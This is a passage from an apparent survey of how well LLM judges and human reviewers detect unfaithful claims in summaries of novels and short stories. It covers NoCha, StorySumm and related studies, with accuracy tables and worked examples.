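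The readers wrote six to ten pairs an hour, but after the first 10 to 15 on a book, they found it much harder to think of good new ones. Two of the researchers also spent about 160 hours each checking claims and writing to the readers, and the reported cost of $3,330 presumably excludes that time. Hamilton, Hicke and colleagues say in *Too Long, Didn't Model* that the cost of annotating long texts by hand has limited the scale of tests based on novels.

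Each model received the whole book and one claim at a time, so the two claims in a pair never appeared together. The prompt required the model to explain its decision in a paragraph before giving a verdict, and to answer "true" only if the entire claim was true according to the book.

### A pair from *The Tainted Cup*

The example on NoCha's website comes from a fantasy mystery by Robert Jackson Bennett. Nusis, a character with specialist skills as an "Apoth", examines a "reagents key" found in a wooden chest that belongs to Rona. The true claim is that, despite her skills, Nusis can't work out what type of portal the key opens. The false claim is that she uses her skills and succeeds. The "key" is actually the cure for dappleglass poisoning, which is why Nusis can't identify a portal.

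One of the models rejected the true claim on the incorrect ground that the key given to Nusis had not come from Rona's chest. The same model correctly labelled the false claim false, without disputing the detail about the chest. A test of only false claims would have marked it correct here, even though its account of where the key came from was inconsistent.

The pairing also catches a judge that rejects the false claim for a bad reason, but only if that reason concerns something both claims share. Suppose the judge had objected to the chest. It would have been right about the false claim by luck, but the true claim also mentions the chest, so the same objection would have led it to reject that claim too and lose the point. A judge can still label both claims correctly and explain its labels badly.

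### What went wrong in the failed pairs

GPT-4o had the best pair accuracy in 2024, at 55.8%, followed by Claude 3 Opus with 49.4% and Gemini 1.5 Pro with 48.1%. Karpinska and colleagues published counts for pairs, true claims and false claims, from which we can work out how each judge answered the pairs it got wrong.

| Judge, whole book | Both right | Both labelled true | Both labelled false | Both wrong |
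|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 55.8% | 21.7% | 20.1% | 2.4% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 49.4% | 32.8% | 15.3% | 2.6% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 48.1% | 11.7% | 35.8% | 4.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 41.0% | 14.3% | 42.5% | 2.2% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 40.2% | 17.0% | 38.6% | 4.2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 34.2% | 17.5% | 43.9% | 4.5% |
| Command R | 19.6% | 39.8% | 33.3% | 7.4% |
| Random guessing | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |

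GPT-4o labelled 77.5% of true claims and 75.9% of false claims correctly. If its errors had been independent, its pair accuracy would have been 0.775 × 0.759, or about 59%. Its actual pair accuracy was three points lower, and the other five closed models (those available only through a company's own service) also scored two to six points below what independent errors would give. A judge that overlooks the detail separating two claims tends to give them the same label, which makes exactly one label wrong. GPT-4o gave both claims the same label in 258 of 617 pairs and got both labels wrong in only 15.

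When GPT-4o gave the two claims different labels, it was right 96% of the time. Someone checking a real summary has only one claim, but they could write an altered version, ask the judge about both, and distrust the verdict if the labels match. On these figures, GPT-4o would have given a usable answer for 58% of the pairs, at twice the price. Karpinska and colleagues did not try this, and the results would depend on how good the altered version was.

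All five open-weight models scored below the 25% expected from random guessing. The best result was 22.5%, from Command R with a simpler prompt, and the worst was 3.9%, from Gemma-10M. A model can score below chance without judging individual claims worse than random guessing would, because giving both claims in a pair the same label earns no credit. Command R did this in 73% of pairs with the standard prompt. Some of the smaller models often failed to return a verdict, which counted as an error. Gemma-10M, for instance, frequently produced computer code instead.

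The models did not all judge the same books. GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo could take in at most 128,000 tokens, and the two Gemini models returned a prohibited-content error for about half of the claims. On the 354 pairs that all six closed models processed, the models ranked in the same order, and GPT-4o scored 58.2%.

### Setting the human score beside the models'

To see how well people do, Karpinska and colleagues found a second reader for each of six books. These readers gave 148 of 152 claims (97.4%) the same label as the people who wrote the claims. This figure counts single claims, so it isn't comparable to GPT-4o's 55.8%. GPT-4o's accuracy on single claims is 76.7%, so the gap is 21 points rather than 42.

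The human score by pairs is less clear. The paper's appendix reports agreement on 72 of 76 pairs (94.7%), but it also refers to just two disputed pairs, which would mean agreement on 74. People scored far higher than the 2024 models by either figure.

In one of the disputed pairs, the second reader misremembered whether a couple had been engaged for two years or three, a detail the book mentions only once. In the other, about *The Great Gatsby*, the reader who wrote the claims had confused the book with the film. The 97.4% therefore measures how often two readers agree.

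Agreement was predictably higher than the 91.3% in FABLES, since the writers aimed for claims that nobody could dispute and the researchers checked every pair for anything subjective. Ordinary model-written summaries aren't prepared this carefully, so human readers would probably do worse than 97% on them.

### Judges that prefer one answer

Claude 3 Opus leaned towards answering "true", accepting 82.2% of true claims but catching only 64.7% of false ones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet leaned towards "false", accepting 55.3% of true claims and catching 83.5% of false ones. GPT-4 Turbo and both Gemini models also leaned towards "false", and GPT-4o was the only closed model that was balanced between the two answers.

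The published mistakes suggest where the leanings come from. In Nora Roberts's *Inheritance*, a ghost called Clover plays music to cheer up the heroine and tries to protect her from an evil spirit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rejected a true claim that called Clover benevolent, because the text does not explicitly say that she is. This is an ordinary state claim, which a reader infers from how the character behaves. A judge that requires an explicit statement will reject many such claims even when they are true.

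Gemini 1.5 Pro made a similar mistake with *How to Solve Your Own Murder*. It rejected the claim that Emily Sparrow was pregnant with John's child, since the book never names the father outright and hints at another man. But the baby grew up and had a daughter, Annie, and late in the book John confesses to Annie that he is her grandfather. To verify the claim, the model needed to connect Emily's pregnancy in 1966 with this conversation in the present day.

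Claude 3 Opus accepted a false claim about an event in a mystery set on a train. According to the claim, none of the writers on board went on an excursion, because they had to take part in a festival event. The writers invited to the festival did stay behind, but Juliet, who is also an accomplished writer, went on the excursion. The passage about the event makes the claim look true, and a reader has to remember that Juliet is a writer to see that it is false.

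Error rates on NoCha don't carry over directly to real summaries. Claude 3 Opus wrongly flagged 17.8% of the true claims in NoCha but only 5% of the faithful claims in FABLES, although it caught fairly similar shares of the false claims, 65% in NoCha and 59% in FABLES. The prompts differed, but the true claims in NoCha are probably also harder to confirm, because readers chose details they expected to be tricky, while summaries mostly stick to the main plot.

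### How much of the book a pair needs

Four readers sorted 121 pairs of claims from eight books by how much text was needed to check them. Each pair was classified by whichever of its two claims needed more. The readers judged that one or two sentences were enough for 12.4% of the pairs, that 39.7% needed a longer passage of up to three or four paragraphs, and that 47.9% needed evidence scattered through the book. False claims needed scattered evidence more often than true ones (47.1% against 38.0%), which fits the idea that ruling something out takes more reading than confirming it.

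Together, the six closed models got 59.8% of the sentence-level pairs right, 47.6% of the passage-level pairs and 41.6% of those that needed the whole book. Accuracy fell, as one would expect, when the pairs required more of the book, but the sentence-level figure is based on just 15 pairs, each judged by up to six models. Individual models did not always follow this pattern. GPT-4 Turbo did better on whole-book pairs, with 20 of 44 right, than on passage-level pairs, with 9 of 34.

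It is more surprising that the models did so badly when two sentences were enough. In "needle in a haystack" tests, where a model must find an unrelated sentence hidden in a long text, GPT-4 Turbo had scored 100% at 128,000 tokens. Karpinska and colleagues suggest that the hidden sentence is easier to find because it doesn't belong in its surroundings. In a novel, the sentence that gives the length of an engagement looks like any other. Part of the gap comes from the scoring, since pair accuracy requires two right answers and the hidden-sentence test requires only one.

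### Search with 5, 25 and 50 excerpts

Karpinska and colleagues also tested GPT-4o with excerpts, averaging 285 words each, that BM25 selected for each claim. The table compares these results with GPT-4o's results on whole books that fit in its context window.

| Evidence given to GPT-4o | Pairs right | True claims right | False claims right | Sentence-level pairs | Passage-level pairs | Whole-book pairs |
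|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 excerpts | 28.2% | 33.7% | 90.0% | 46.7% | 22.9% | 25.9% |
| 25 excerpts | 44.1% | 57.5% | 81.7% | 66.7% | 43.8% | 29.3% |
| 50 excerpts | 49.7% | 65.7% | 79.6% | 73.3% | 45.8% | 41.4% |
| Whole book | 55.8% | 77.5% | 75.9% | 61.5% | 64.7% | 47.7% |

With five excerpts, GPT-4o labelled 90.0% of false claims correctly, the highest rate for any judge in the study. It did so by labelling most claims false, including two thirds of the true ones. In 62% of pairs, it labelled both claims false. Five excerpts come to about 1,400 words, so they often contained nothing that supported a true claim, and GPT-4o treated missing support as a reason to answer "false", as GPT-4 Turbo had tended to do in FABLES.

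More excerpts gave the judge more chances to find support. With the whole book instead of five excerpts, its accuracy was 44 points higher on true claims and 14 points lower on false ones. Balanced accuracy rose from 62% to 70%, 73% and finally 77% as the judge received more text. Accuracy on false claims probably fell because a judge that rejects fewer claims overall will reject fewer false ones by default, and because more text contains more passages that resemble what a false claim describes.

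For sentence-level pairs, the judge did at least as well with 50 excerpts as with the whole book (11 of 15 pairs against 8 of 13), but there are too few pairs to say which is better. For passage-level pairs, it did clearly better with the whole book. BM25 ranks excerpts by score, so the judge received them out of order, and a conversation that runs over several paragraphs may be split up or missing its middle.

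This comparison is cleaner than the one in *VeriTrail*, where search beat whole-text checking but different models did the judging. Here GPT-4o judged in both cases, and on the pairs that all the closed models processed, its accuracy was 58.2% with the whole book and 51.0% with search. Search reached most of the whole-book accuracy with 50 excerpts, which made up 17% of a book on average. It also works for books that are too long for a model to take in whole. On the five books above 180,000 tokens, GPT-4o with 50 excerpts got 44 of 64 pairs right, a better rate than on shorter books.

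### The same claim with less text around it

If a short passage settles a claim, the rest of the book should make no difference. Karpinska and colleagues tested this on the four collections of stories or essays in NoCha. They used the same pairs of claims twice, once with the entire collection of 80,000 to 129,000 tokens and once with only the relevant story, which averaged 8,500 tokens.

Claude 3 Opus got 26 of 69 pairs right (37.7%) with the collection and 44 (63.8%) with the story alone. Most of the difference came from false claims. It caught 81% of them with just the story and 62% with the collection, while its accuracy on true claims hardly changed. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from 39.1% with the collection to 50.7% with the story alone, but the extra text lowered its accuracy more on true claims than on false ones. In both models, irrelevant text seems to have strengthened an existing tendency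 to favor one answer.

Other models can be compared on the 25 pairs that every model processed with both the whole collection and the story alone. GPT-4o got 12 pairs right with the collection and 18 with the story alone. Gemini 1.5 Pro went from 14 to 16, and Gemini 1.5 Flash stayed at 12. The Gemini models may be less affected by extra text, but a difference of a few pairs is too small to establish that.

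The task was still hard with short texts, where the best score with only the relevant story was GPT-4o's 65.2%. Qwen-2-72B, an open model whose context window was too short for a novel, got 60.9% of the pairs right when it had the story, close to Claude 3 Opus's score. Its trouble with a whole book would have come at least partly from the length of the text, and not only from the reasoning that the claims require.

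The length of a novel had no clear effect on accuracy. Claude 3 Opus scored 56.8% on books under 75,000 tokens, 48.5% on those up to 127,000 and 49.1% on those up to 180,000, and the correlation between length and accuracy was not statistically significant for any of the six closed models. This is consistent with the result for collections, which keep the claims fixed and change only the text around them. Novels differ in how complicated they are and in how hard their readers made the claims, and these differences can hide an effect of length.

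### Invented worlds

Karpinska and colleagues sorted 65 of the books by setting. The six closed models together scored 56.4% on historical fiction, 46.8% on contemporary fiction and 38.8% on speculative fiction, which includes fantasy, science fiction and ghost stories. They explain the gap by noting that a model can fall back on general knowledge when a novel takes place in the real world. When the world is invented, the model has to learn its rules from the book, including what a reagents key is.

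The historical score is somewhat suspect. It rests on only 67 pairs, from books set before the Second World War. These probably include *Little Women*, *Anne of Green Gables* and *The Great Gatsby*, with 15 pairs each, and the models were almost certainly trained on all three. GPT-4o got 11 of the 15 *Gatsby* pairs right, well above its average. But Claude 3.5 Sonnet got only 11 of 48 pairs right on the classics short enough for it to process, so familiarity did not help every model.

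The eight-point difference between contemporary and speculative fiction is based on far more pairs and almost entirely on recent books. Speculative novels were also longer, averaging 148,000 tokens against 115,000 for contemporary ones, but length made no clear difference elsewhere, so the invented settings are the likelier cause.

### Right verdicts with wrong explanations

Three of the researchers read the models' explanations for claims about seven books they knew. For the claims a model had labelled correctly, they counted how often its explanation contained an error.

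| Judge | Correct labels with a wrong explanation |
|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 16.9% (13 of 77) |
| GPT-4o | 21.7% (15 of 69) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 28.3% (13 of 46) |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 45.0% (27 of 60) |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 65.9% (27 of 41) |

Some of these errors do little harm. Claude 3 Opus correctly accepted a claim about a dream that two characters share in *Assassin Eighteen*, but it named the wrong people as their rescuers. Other errors would mislead anyone who relied on them. One false claim about *Inheritance* was that Owen Poole, the cousin of a man named Trey, becomes involved in solving a mystery. Owen does become involved, but he is the heroine's cousin, not Trey's. Claude 3.5 Sonnet correctly labelled the claim false, but it accepted that Owen was Trey's cousin and rejected his part in the mystery. An editor who followed this explanation would delete the true part of the claim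 and keep the error.

A quotation doesn't guarantee that a model's explanation is reliable either. GPT-4o correctly rejected a claim about the thriller *Safe and Sound*, but the line it quoted in support, in which one character grabs another by the neck, does not appear in the book. Claude 3 Opus used quotation marks in about half of its explanations, equally often for right and wrong verdicts. The quotations that the researchers checked were genuine, so a real quotation can accompany a wrong verdict.

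The explanations seem to have had little effect on the verdicts. Although the prompt asked for the explanation first, Claude 3 Opus used "true" or "false" in its opening sentence 68% of the time. In a pilot with 176 pairs, Opus's accuracy was 39.8% whether it explained before answering, afterwards or not at all, and GPT-4o's varied by less than two percentage points.

In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) studied this problem with judges that choose the better of two summaries. They changed only irrelevant labels, such as whether a summary came from an LLM or from older software. The judges' choices and explanations both shifted towards the labels. The shift was much smaller when the judge first had to write notes with cited passages, could not edit those notes later, and scored the summaries from them alone. Checking a claim against a novel is a different task, but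 such notes would at least give an editor passages to look up.

### Scores since 2024

*CLIPPER* (Pham, Chang and Iyyer, 2025) reports that by February 2025 the best score had risen to 67.4%, from OpenAI's o1-preview. A judge that gets both claims right in 67.4% of pairs is right on at most 83.7% of single claims. o1-preview was probably close to that limit, since the 2024 models seldom got both claims in a pair wrong.

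Small open models were still near or below chance. Pham and colleagues report 24.1% for Qwen2.5-7B and 16.5% for Llama-3.1-8B before any training for the task. *Does quantization affect models' performance on long-context tasks?* (Mekala, Atmakuru and colleagues, May 2025) studied quantization, which stores a model's numbers less precisely to save memory. It tested five open models with 7 to 72 billion parameters on 723 of the pairs and found an average accuracy of about 30%. The average loss from quantization on NoCha was small because accuracy was already low, but one 8-bit method lowered the score of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 by about 11 points. An open model's score may therefore not hold for the quantized copy that people run.

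In December 2025, Li, Li and colleagues suggested in *Mindscape-Aware Retrieval Augmented Generation for Improved Long Context Understanding* that search fails partly because a claim alone gives too little indication of where it belongs in the story. They gave a summary of the book to both the judge and a search model trained to use summaries. The judge, Qwen2.5-72B, which they had not trained for the task, scored 33.3%, 38.1% and 41.3% with ordinary search for 3, 5 and 10 passages. With the summary, it scored 41.3%, 44.4% and 52.4%. It scored only 31.7% with the summary and no passages, so the summary seems to have helped the model find and interpret evidence but not to have been enough on its own.

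These scores come from the public sample of 63 pairs about classic novels, so each pair counts for 1.6 percentage points. The gain with ten passages is seven pairs. The models may also have memorized the novels' plots. A smaller model that Li and colleagues trained for such tasks scored between 49% and 56%.

Scores from different dates are also not strictly comparable. According to NoCha's project page, the researchers added 164 pairs from 13 more books in November 2024 and used them to test only the models that had beaten chance on the original set. The 67.4% is the score of the best model of early 2025. Much stronger models have appeared since, so it may understate what a judge with the whole book can do in late 2026.

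## Short stories and the errors human reviewers miss: StorySumm

The tests on novels don't show how much of the difficulty comes from length. A language-model judge may miss an invented scene in a 120,000-token book because it lost track of the text, and a human reader may miss an error because they forgot a detail from an early chapter. *STORYSUMM* (Subbiah, Ladhak and colleagues, 2024) removed length as a factor by using stories that average 767 words, short enough to read in a few minutes and keep on screen while checking a summary. People and models still missed many of the errors in the summaries.

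### Ninety-six summaries, three kinds of review

The 32 stories come from two Reddit forums where amateurs post their fiction. Subbiah and colleagues wanted obscure stories because summaries of them are unlikely to be in models' training data. Davinci-3, ChatGPT and Claude 2 each wrote one-paragraph summaries of 11 of the stories, and GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 did the same for the other 21.

The researchers first compared pools of reviewers. Four workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, and four from Upwork gave each summary a single label. A summary counted as faithful if at least three of the four workers in a pool passed it. The Mechanical Turk workers passed 97% of the summaries, the Upwork workers 64%, and the researchers, who did the same task, 45%. These percentages match the results for the 33 summaries by the older models, only 8 of which are faithful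 by the study's final labels. If the percentages cover only those summaries, the Mechanical Turk workers caught at most one of the 25 unfaithful ones.

Three further reviews covered all 96 summaries.

1. Annotators: three Upwork workers labelled every sentence and explained each objection. A summary counted as unfaithful if two of them rejected the same sentence.
2. Experts: three of the researchers judged whole summaries, then discussed every disagreement until they settled it.
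3. Assisted reviewers: GPT-4 listed suspected errors in each summary. Three other Upwork workers read the list, said why they agreed or disagreed with each item, and labelled the summary.

To merge the results, the researchers accepted every error that the annotators or the experts had found. They checked each error the assisted reviewers had reported and rejected the mistaken reports. That left 36 faithful summaries (37.5%) and 60 unfaithful ones. The annotators had caught 35 of the 60 (58%), the experts 43 (72%) and the assisted reviewers 50 (83%). However, the assisted reviewers had also flagged 15 of the 36 faithful summaries.

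The annotators missed 25 unfaithful summaries even though they agreed almost perfectly, with a Fleiss's kappa (a version of kappa for more than two people) of 0.85. The three experts, who found more, were initially unanimous on only 46% of the summaries. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because people usually agree less about whole summaries than about sentences. But high agreement doesn't show that labels are complete, since reviewers can all skim past the same detail. The same caution applies to the 91.3% agreement in FABLES, and less to the 97.4% in NoCha, where readers wrote the errors on purpose.

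All three groups caught the same 20 unfaithful summaries, exactly two groups caught another 28, and only one group caught each of the other 12. These overlaps give a rough estimate of how many all three groups missed. The annotators and experts together found 54 unfaithful summaries, and the assisted reviewers caught 44 of those, or 81%. If the assisted reviewers also caught 81% of all the unfaithful summaries, their 50 catches imply a total of about 61, one more than the merged labels contain. The true total is probably higher, because an error subtle enough for two groups to miss is more likely to be missed by the third.

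### Easy and hard errors

The errors that every group caught mostly concern the main events. In one summary, a traveller trades a gold coin for 15 silver coins rather than the three in the story. In another, Daniel agrees to go to rehab when he first wakes up in hospital, but in the story he does not.

The errors that only one group caught are easy to miss. Only the annotators noticed that one summary has Jane force Margot to throw some tracking tags out of a car window, when in the story Jane throws them herself. The assisted reviewers were the only ones to notice that a summary had merged two men, one who turns the heroine down and his husband, who insults her.

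A third case, which only the experts caught, is a state claim. Someone tells a stray terrier "I'll see you tomorrow", and he thinks the last word is his name. The story is told from his point of view and gives his name as Tomorrow. The summary repeats this as fact, and a checker that looks for a supporting sentence will find one in the story.

Even in a very short story, the evidence needed to check a claim can be spread widely through the text. One narrator spends Valentine's Day dreaming of the woman who is coming to dinner and repeating that her heart is his. The ending reveals that he plans to cut out her heart and eat it, which changes the meaning of the earlier lines. Claude 2's summary says that he dreams of finding love, and the annotators accepted this as faithful. In another story, a narrator visits the grave of a mother who had been cruel. Davinci-3, ChatGPT and Claude 2 all described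 the visit as fond or comforting, so comparing their summaries would not have exposed the mistake.

Subbiah and colleagues expect errors to become harder to detect as models improve. By the annotators' labels, all three annotators marked the same sentence in 9 of the 15 unfaithful summaries by older models, but in 5 of the 20 by newer ones. The trend is weaker in the merged labels, where all three groups caught 10 of 25 unfaithful summaries by older models and 10 of 35 by newer ones. The newer models also summarised different and longer stories, which may explain part of the trend.

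### LLM judges on the same summaries

The table compares the human groups with some of the automatic checkers, using the merged labels. The counts are calculated from the percentages Subbiah and colleagues published.

| Checker | Unfaithful summaries caught (of 60) | Faithful summaries flagged (of 36) | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators | 35 | 0 (by definition) | 79.2% |
| Experts | 43 | 0 (by definition) | 85.8% |
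| Assisted reviewers | 50 | 15 | 70.8% |
| GPT-4, claim by claim | 35 | 10 | 65.3% |
| GPT-4, whole summary | 21 | 7 | 57.8% |
| GPT-4, whole summary, reasoning first | 5 | 1 | 52.8% |
| Claude 3, whole summary | 5 | 0 | 54.2% |
| MiniCheck | 48 | 31 | 46.9% |

The judges that saw a whole summary in one prompt passed 71% to 97% of the summaries as faithful. Asking GPT-4 to write out its reasoning first made it much more lenient. It did best with the method from FABLES, in which ChatGPT splits the summary into claims and GPT-4 judges each one. With this method it caught 35 unfaithful summaries, up from 21, so splitting seems well worth the effort here. MiniCheck instead flagged 79 of the 96 summaries and did slightly worse than random guessing. All these judges date from 2024 or earlier, and current models may do considerably better.

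The human scores in the table are inflated. The researchers accepted every error that annotators or experts reported, so neither group could have a false alarm counted against it or score below 50%, however many errors it missed. But a judge that flagged a summary outside the 60 lost points even if it had found a real error that everyone else had missed.

This matters most when comparing the annotators with claim-by-claim GPT-4. Both caught the same number of unfaithful summaries, so the 14-point gap in balanced accuracy comes entirely from GPT-4's ten false alarms. Some of these are probably real mistakes, but the comparison can't show how many, or how many false alarms the annotators would have had under the same rules. Similarly, the assisted reviewers rank last among the human groups because the researchers screened their reports and no one else's.

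### How incomplete labels change a judge's score

Most projects have only one set of human labels, and StorySumm shows that this can hide a large gap between a language-model judge and experts. Measured against the annotators' labels alone, claim-by-claim GPT-4 scored 67.1% and the experts 68.7%. Measured against the merged labels, the experts were 20 points ahead. Under the annotators' labels, 19 of the experts' 43 correct flags had counted as mistakes.

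The annotators' incomplete labels made GPT-4 look less precise and more thorough than it was. GPT-4 flagged 45 summaries, of which the annotators had passed 21. Eleven of those 21 were unfaithful according to the merged labels, which raised its precision from 53% to 78%. But the merged labels also included errors in the summaries that both GPT-4 and the annotators had missed, so its recall fell from 69% to 58%. Balanced accuracy moved by less than two points, so it did not reflect most of this change.

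Labels can also wrongly mark supported claims as unsupported. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Seo, Han and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,749 items from 14 fact-checking collections and found 117 mislabelled and 159 ambiguous. In one set of news summaries, the review reduced the number of items marked as unsupported from 47 to 21. Correcting the labels and removing the ambiguous items moved a seven-billion-parameter version of MiniCheck from second place to fifth in a ranking of nine checkers. People reviewed only items where a language model had disagreed with the label and given a convincing reason. Errors shared by the models and the labels would therefore have stayed in the data, which may favour LLM judges over other kinds of checker.

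Zhang and colleagues found that whole-summary labels follow the average quality of a summary's sentences. If so, they point out, a checker can top the ranking by being lenient in the same way as the people who made the labels.

### Errors that readers disagree about

Some of the annotators' misses may be differences of opinion. *Is the Top Still Spinning?* (Subbiah, Kim and colleagues, 2025) marks which of StorySumm's 568 sentences reasonable readers could judge differently, and these include most of the unfaithful ones. In one story, a beam of light carries off a man and he meets "strange figures", which the summary calls aliens. Many readers accept this, while others object that it isn't explicit in the story.

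Ambiguity came most often from vague or slightly shifted wording. Other sentences assumed a small detail, left out a cause, or stated outright what the author had only hinted at. The last kind was the rarest, so most of the ambiguity came from careless summarising rather than from the stories. People write ambiguous sentences too. Three readers gave the same label to 76% of the sentences in summaries by graduate students and 73% of those in summaries by models, a difference that was not statistically significant.

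All three readers agreed on only 73% of the sentences, which is hard to reconcile with the original annotators' kappa of 0.85. Even if two of the three agreed on every remaining sentence, their kappa could not exceed 0.82. The comparison covered only some of the stories, but the original annotators' near-perfect agreement in 2024 may have been unusual.

The 2025 study also tested asking a model to rewrite a sentence if it was unfaithful or ambiguous, instead of asking for a verdict, and counted any change as an alarm. Against the faithfulness labels, Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached a balanced accuracy of 67% to 68%, depending on the prompt, and the GPT-4 model 55% to 65%. These scores are for sentences, so they aren't comparable with the whole-summary scores above. With the prompt that targeted both unfaithfulness and ambiguity, Claude changed 341 of the 568 sentences, which is too many for an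 editor who only wants to find mistakes. But the changes were useful, since in a test of rewritten sentences, most readers judged 89% of the new versions faithful, compared with 20% of the originals.

Jeong, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Agent-as-Judge for Factual Summarization of Long Narratives*, tried to help a judge check claims about states by giving it a list of the relationships between characters. GPT-4o-mini extracts the relationships from the text several times, and the program keeps those that recur. For each claim, the judge receives the three relationships that match it best and the most similar scene. On StorySumm, the share of claims that passed had a rank correlation of 0.43 with human scores, compared with 0.30 without the list.

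The researchers did not divide these short stories into scenes, so the judge always had the whole story. The gain therefore can't have come from better search, and it suggests that the model had trouble working out relationships even with the full text. However, with 96 summaries, a correlation of 0.43 has a margin of error of about ±0.17. The list helped more on FABLES, where the correlation rose from 0.25 to 0.47.

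### Writers judge summaries of their own stories

A story's author can judge a summary of it without having to read the story first, and is unlikely to miss a twist. In *Reading Subtext*, Subbiah, Zhang and colleagues (2024) recruited nine writers, eight of them with a writing degree, who supplied 25 stories they had never put online. The longest had just under 10,000 tokens. GPT-4, Claude 2.1 and Llama 2 70B summarised the stories, though Claude refused two because of their content. The writers rated each summary from 1 to 4 on faithfulness and three other qualities. This took them 5 to 10 minutes per story, while the researchers needed 60 to 90 minutes to read a story and review its summaries.

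The writers gave the top rating for faithfulness to 44% of GPT-4's summaries, 30% of Claude's and 8% of Llama's. These shares probably overstate how many summaries were faithful. Seven of the writers also marked individual errors, and they marked an average of 0.89 faithfulness errors in summaries with the top rating, about the same as in those rated 3. The writers seem to have forgiven mistakes in summaries they otherwise liked. The labels that Zhang and colleagues studied show a similar pattern.

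GPT-4 and Claude, which could process a whole story at once, made 42 of the marked faithfulness errors. Thirteen concerned feelings, 11 actions, 11 causes, and seven characters or settings. In one story, the line "The cold settled into me" means that the narrator dies on a summit, but the summary says that the narrator decided to stay there. Another summary says that a character has a difficult relationship with her mother, but the two are close, and the difficulty was that the mother had nearly died of cancer. The writers also gave all three models' summaries lower average ratings when the story had an unreliable narrator, though only ten stories did and the differences were modest.

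The models' faithfulness ratings were a poor substitute for the writers'. GPT-4's ratings had a correlation of 0.37 with the writers', and Claude's 0.05. Claude gave the top rating to 85% of the summaries, while the writers gave it to 27%. GPT-4 overrated its own summaries, as it had in FABLES, giving 64% of them the top rating.

The FABLES method, which checks summaries claim by claim, did not solve the problem. Its results had a correlation of 0.29 with the writers' ratings, and it passed about 99% of the claims from each of the three models, although the writers had found Llama's summaries far worse than the others. It had been the best automatic checker in StorySumm.

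Writers' ratings can also be wrong, because each story was judged only by its writer, who knew what they had meant to convey. A writer may fault a summary for missing something that an attentive reader could not have found in the story, and there was no second reader to catch this.

### Reviewers who see a model's suggestions

StorySumm's assisted reviewers caught the most errors and raised at least 15 false alarms, and the instructions to GPT-4 help explain both. The prompt told GPT-4 to name a possible inconsistency and not to answer that there was none, so reviewers got a list of possible errors even when a summary was faithful. In one story, Margaret Scott curses the narrator's father, and the narrator has to live with the effects. GPT-4 flagged a summary that called the narrator a victim of the curse, because the father was its target. The reviewers agreed, although the narrator says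 that Scott "cursed me to this life". They correctly rejected GPT-4's two other suggestions.

The kind of help made a large difference. On the 33 summaries by older models, Subbiah and colleagues also tried two other kinds of help, and no help.

| What the reviewers saw besides story and summary | Unfaithful summaries caught (of 25) | Faithful summaries passed (of 8) | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
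| Nothing | 12 | 8 | 74.0% |
| A critique by Claude | 9 | 5 | 49.2% |
| One suspected error, with GPT-4's arguments for and against | 16 | 5 | 63.3% |
| Several suspected errors from GPT-4 | 21 | 7 | 85.8% |

People did worse with Claude's critique than alone. The published example suggests why. The critique correctly notes that Daniel agrees to rehab at a different point in the story, but calls this minor and concludes that the summary is consistent. A reviewer who trusts that conclusion will pass an unfaithful summary even though the critique describes its error. A list of suspicions gives reviewers no such conclusion to copy. However, the sample has only eight faithful summaries, and the result in the last row benefits from the merged labels, which include the errors that this group found.

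A much larger experiment at Google DeepMind had similar results. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, had people check sentences written by the model Gemini against the web, with or without help from an AI fact-checker. They focused on 280 sentences the fact-checker was unsure about. On these, people working alone were right 69.3% of the time, and people who saw the search results and selected quotations were right 73.3% of the time. When people also saw the fact-checker's reasoning and verdicts, they did better when the fact-checker was right and worse when it was wrong, with no clear gain overall.

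After the pool of reviewers had gained practice, the quotations no longer helped significantly, and showing the full reasoning, with verdicts and confidence, lowered accuracy. Searching the web is a different task from checking a story, but the result suggests that reviewers of a long text should see the relevant passages without the judge's verdict, at least at first. Even this may mislead them on a claim such as "she never forgave him", since the passages can leave out a reconciliation.

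Suggestions cause a separate problem when the resulting labels are used to score a model. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) reports that, in a subjective labelling task, showing people GPT-4's suggestions raised the overlap between their labels and GPT-4's by 40% or more. A model tested against such labels would look better without having improved. *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a study of labelling what a text reveals about its speaker, reduced this risk by showing people the model's answer only after they had recorded their own. The model's answers still revealed some cases that people had overlooked.

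Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?*, did not take this precaution. They compared the labels in two collections of news summaries with GPT-5 Mini's and Gemini 2.5 Flash's verdicts. Two of the researchers then settled 141 disputed cases while able to see the original label and both models' explanations. If they still disagreed after discussion, the models' verdicts counted as votes. The new labels raised the models' measured accuracy by 2 to 9 percentage points.

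The two reviewers sided with the models in 43 of the 44 cases where both models flagged a summary that the original label had passed, but in only 27 of the 40 cases where both models passed a summary that the label had flagged. Many of the 43 summaries probably do contain errors, since StorySumm shows how often people overlook an error that is obvious once someone points it out. But StorySumm's reviewers also accepted the false objection about the curse, and without a separate check of the 43 cases we can't tell how many of those objections are also false.

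## Outlines as a way round reading the whole book: CLIPPER and HAMLET

FABLES and NoCha both depended on people who had read whole novels, so neither has more than about 3,000 claims. An LLM can write far more claims at much lower cost if it first shortens each book and works from the short version. Pham and colleagues used this method to build CLIPPER, a collection of 19,000 claims for training small models to check statements about novels. HAMLET, a test of how well models summarise novels, instead has the judge read only about ten pages of the book at a time.

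### From a novel to a training example

Pham and colleagues started with 479 novels from Project Gutenberg, a free library of out-of-copyright books. Claude did most of the work on them, and GPT-4o removed duplicates.

1. The model outlines each chapter, giving a one-sentence synopsis, up to seven events in a sentence each, and a list of characters. It also summarises the whole book in at most 1,000 words. A 74,000-token novel shrinks to about 7,000 tokens of outline.
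2. From the outlines and the summary, it writes true claims that combine several related events, either from one chapter or from several. It adds its reasoning and the chapters involved.
3. It writes a false version of each claim, which should differ in one detail and still sound plausible.
4. After removing duplicates, an LLM checks each part of a claim against the outline and summary, and the program drops claims that fail.

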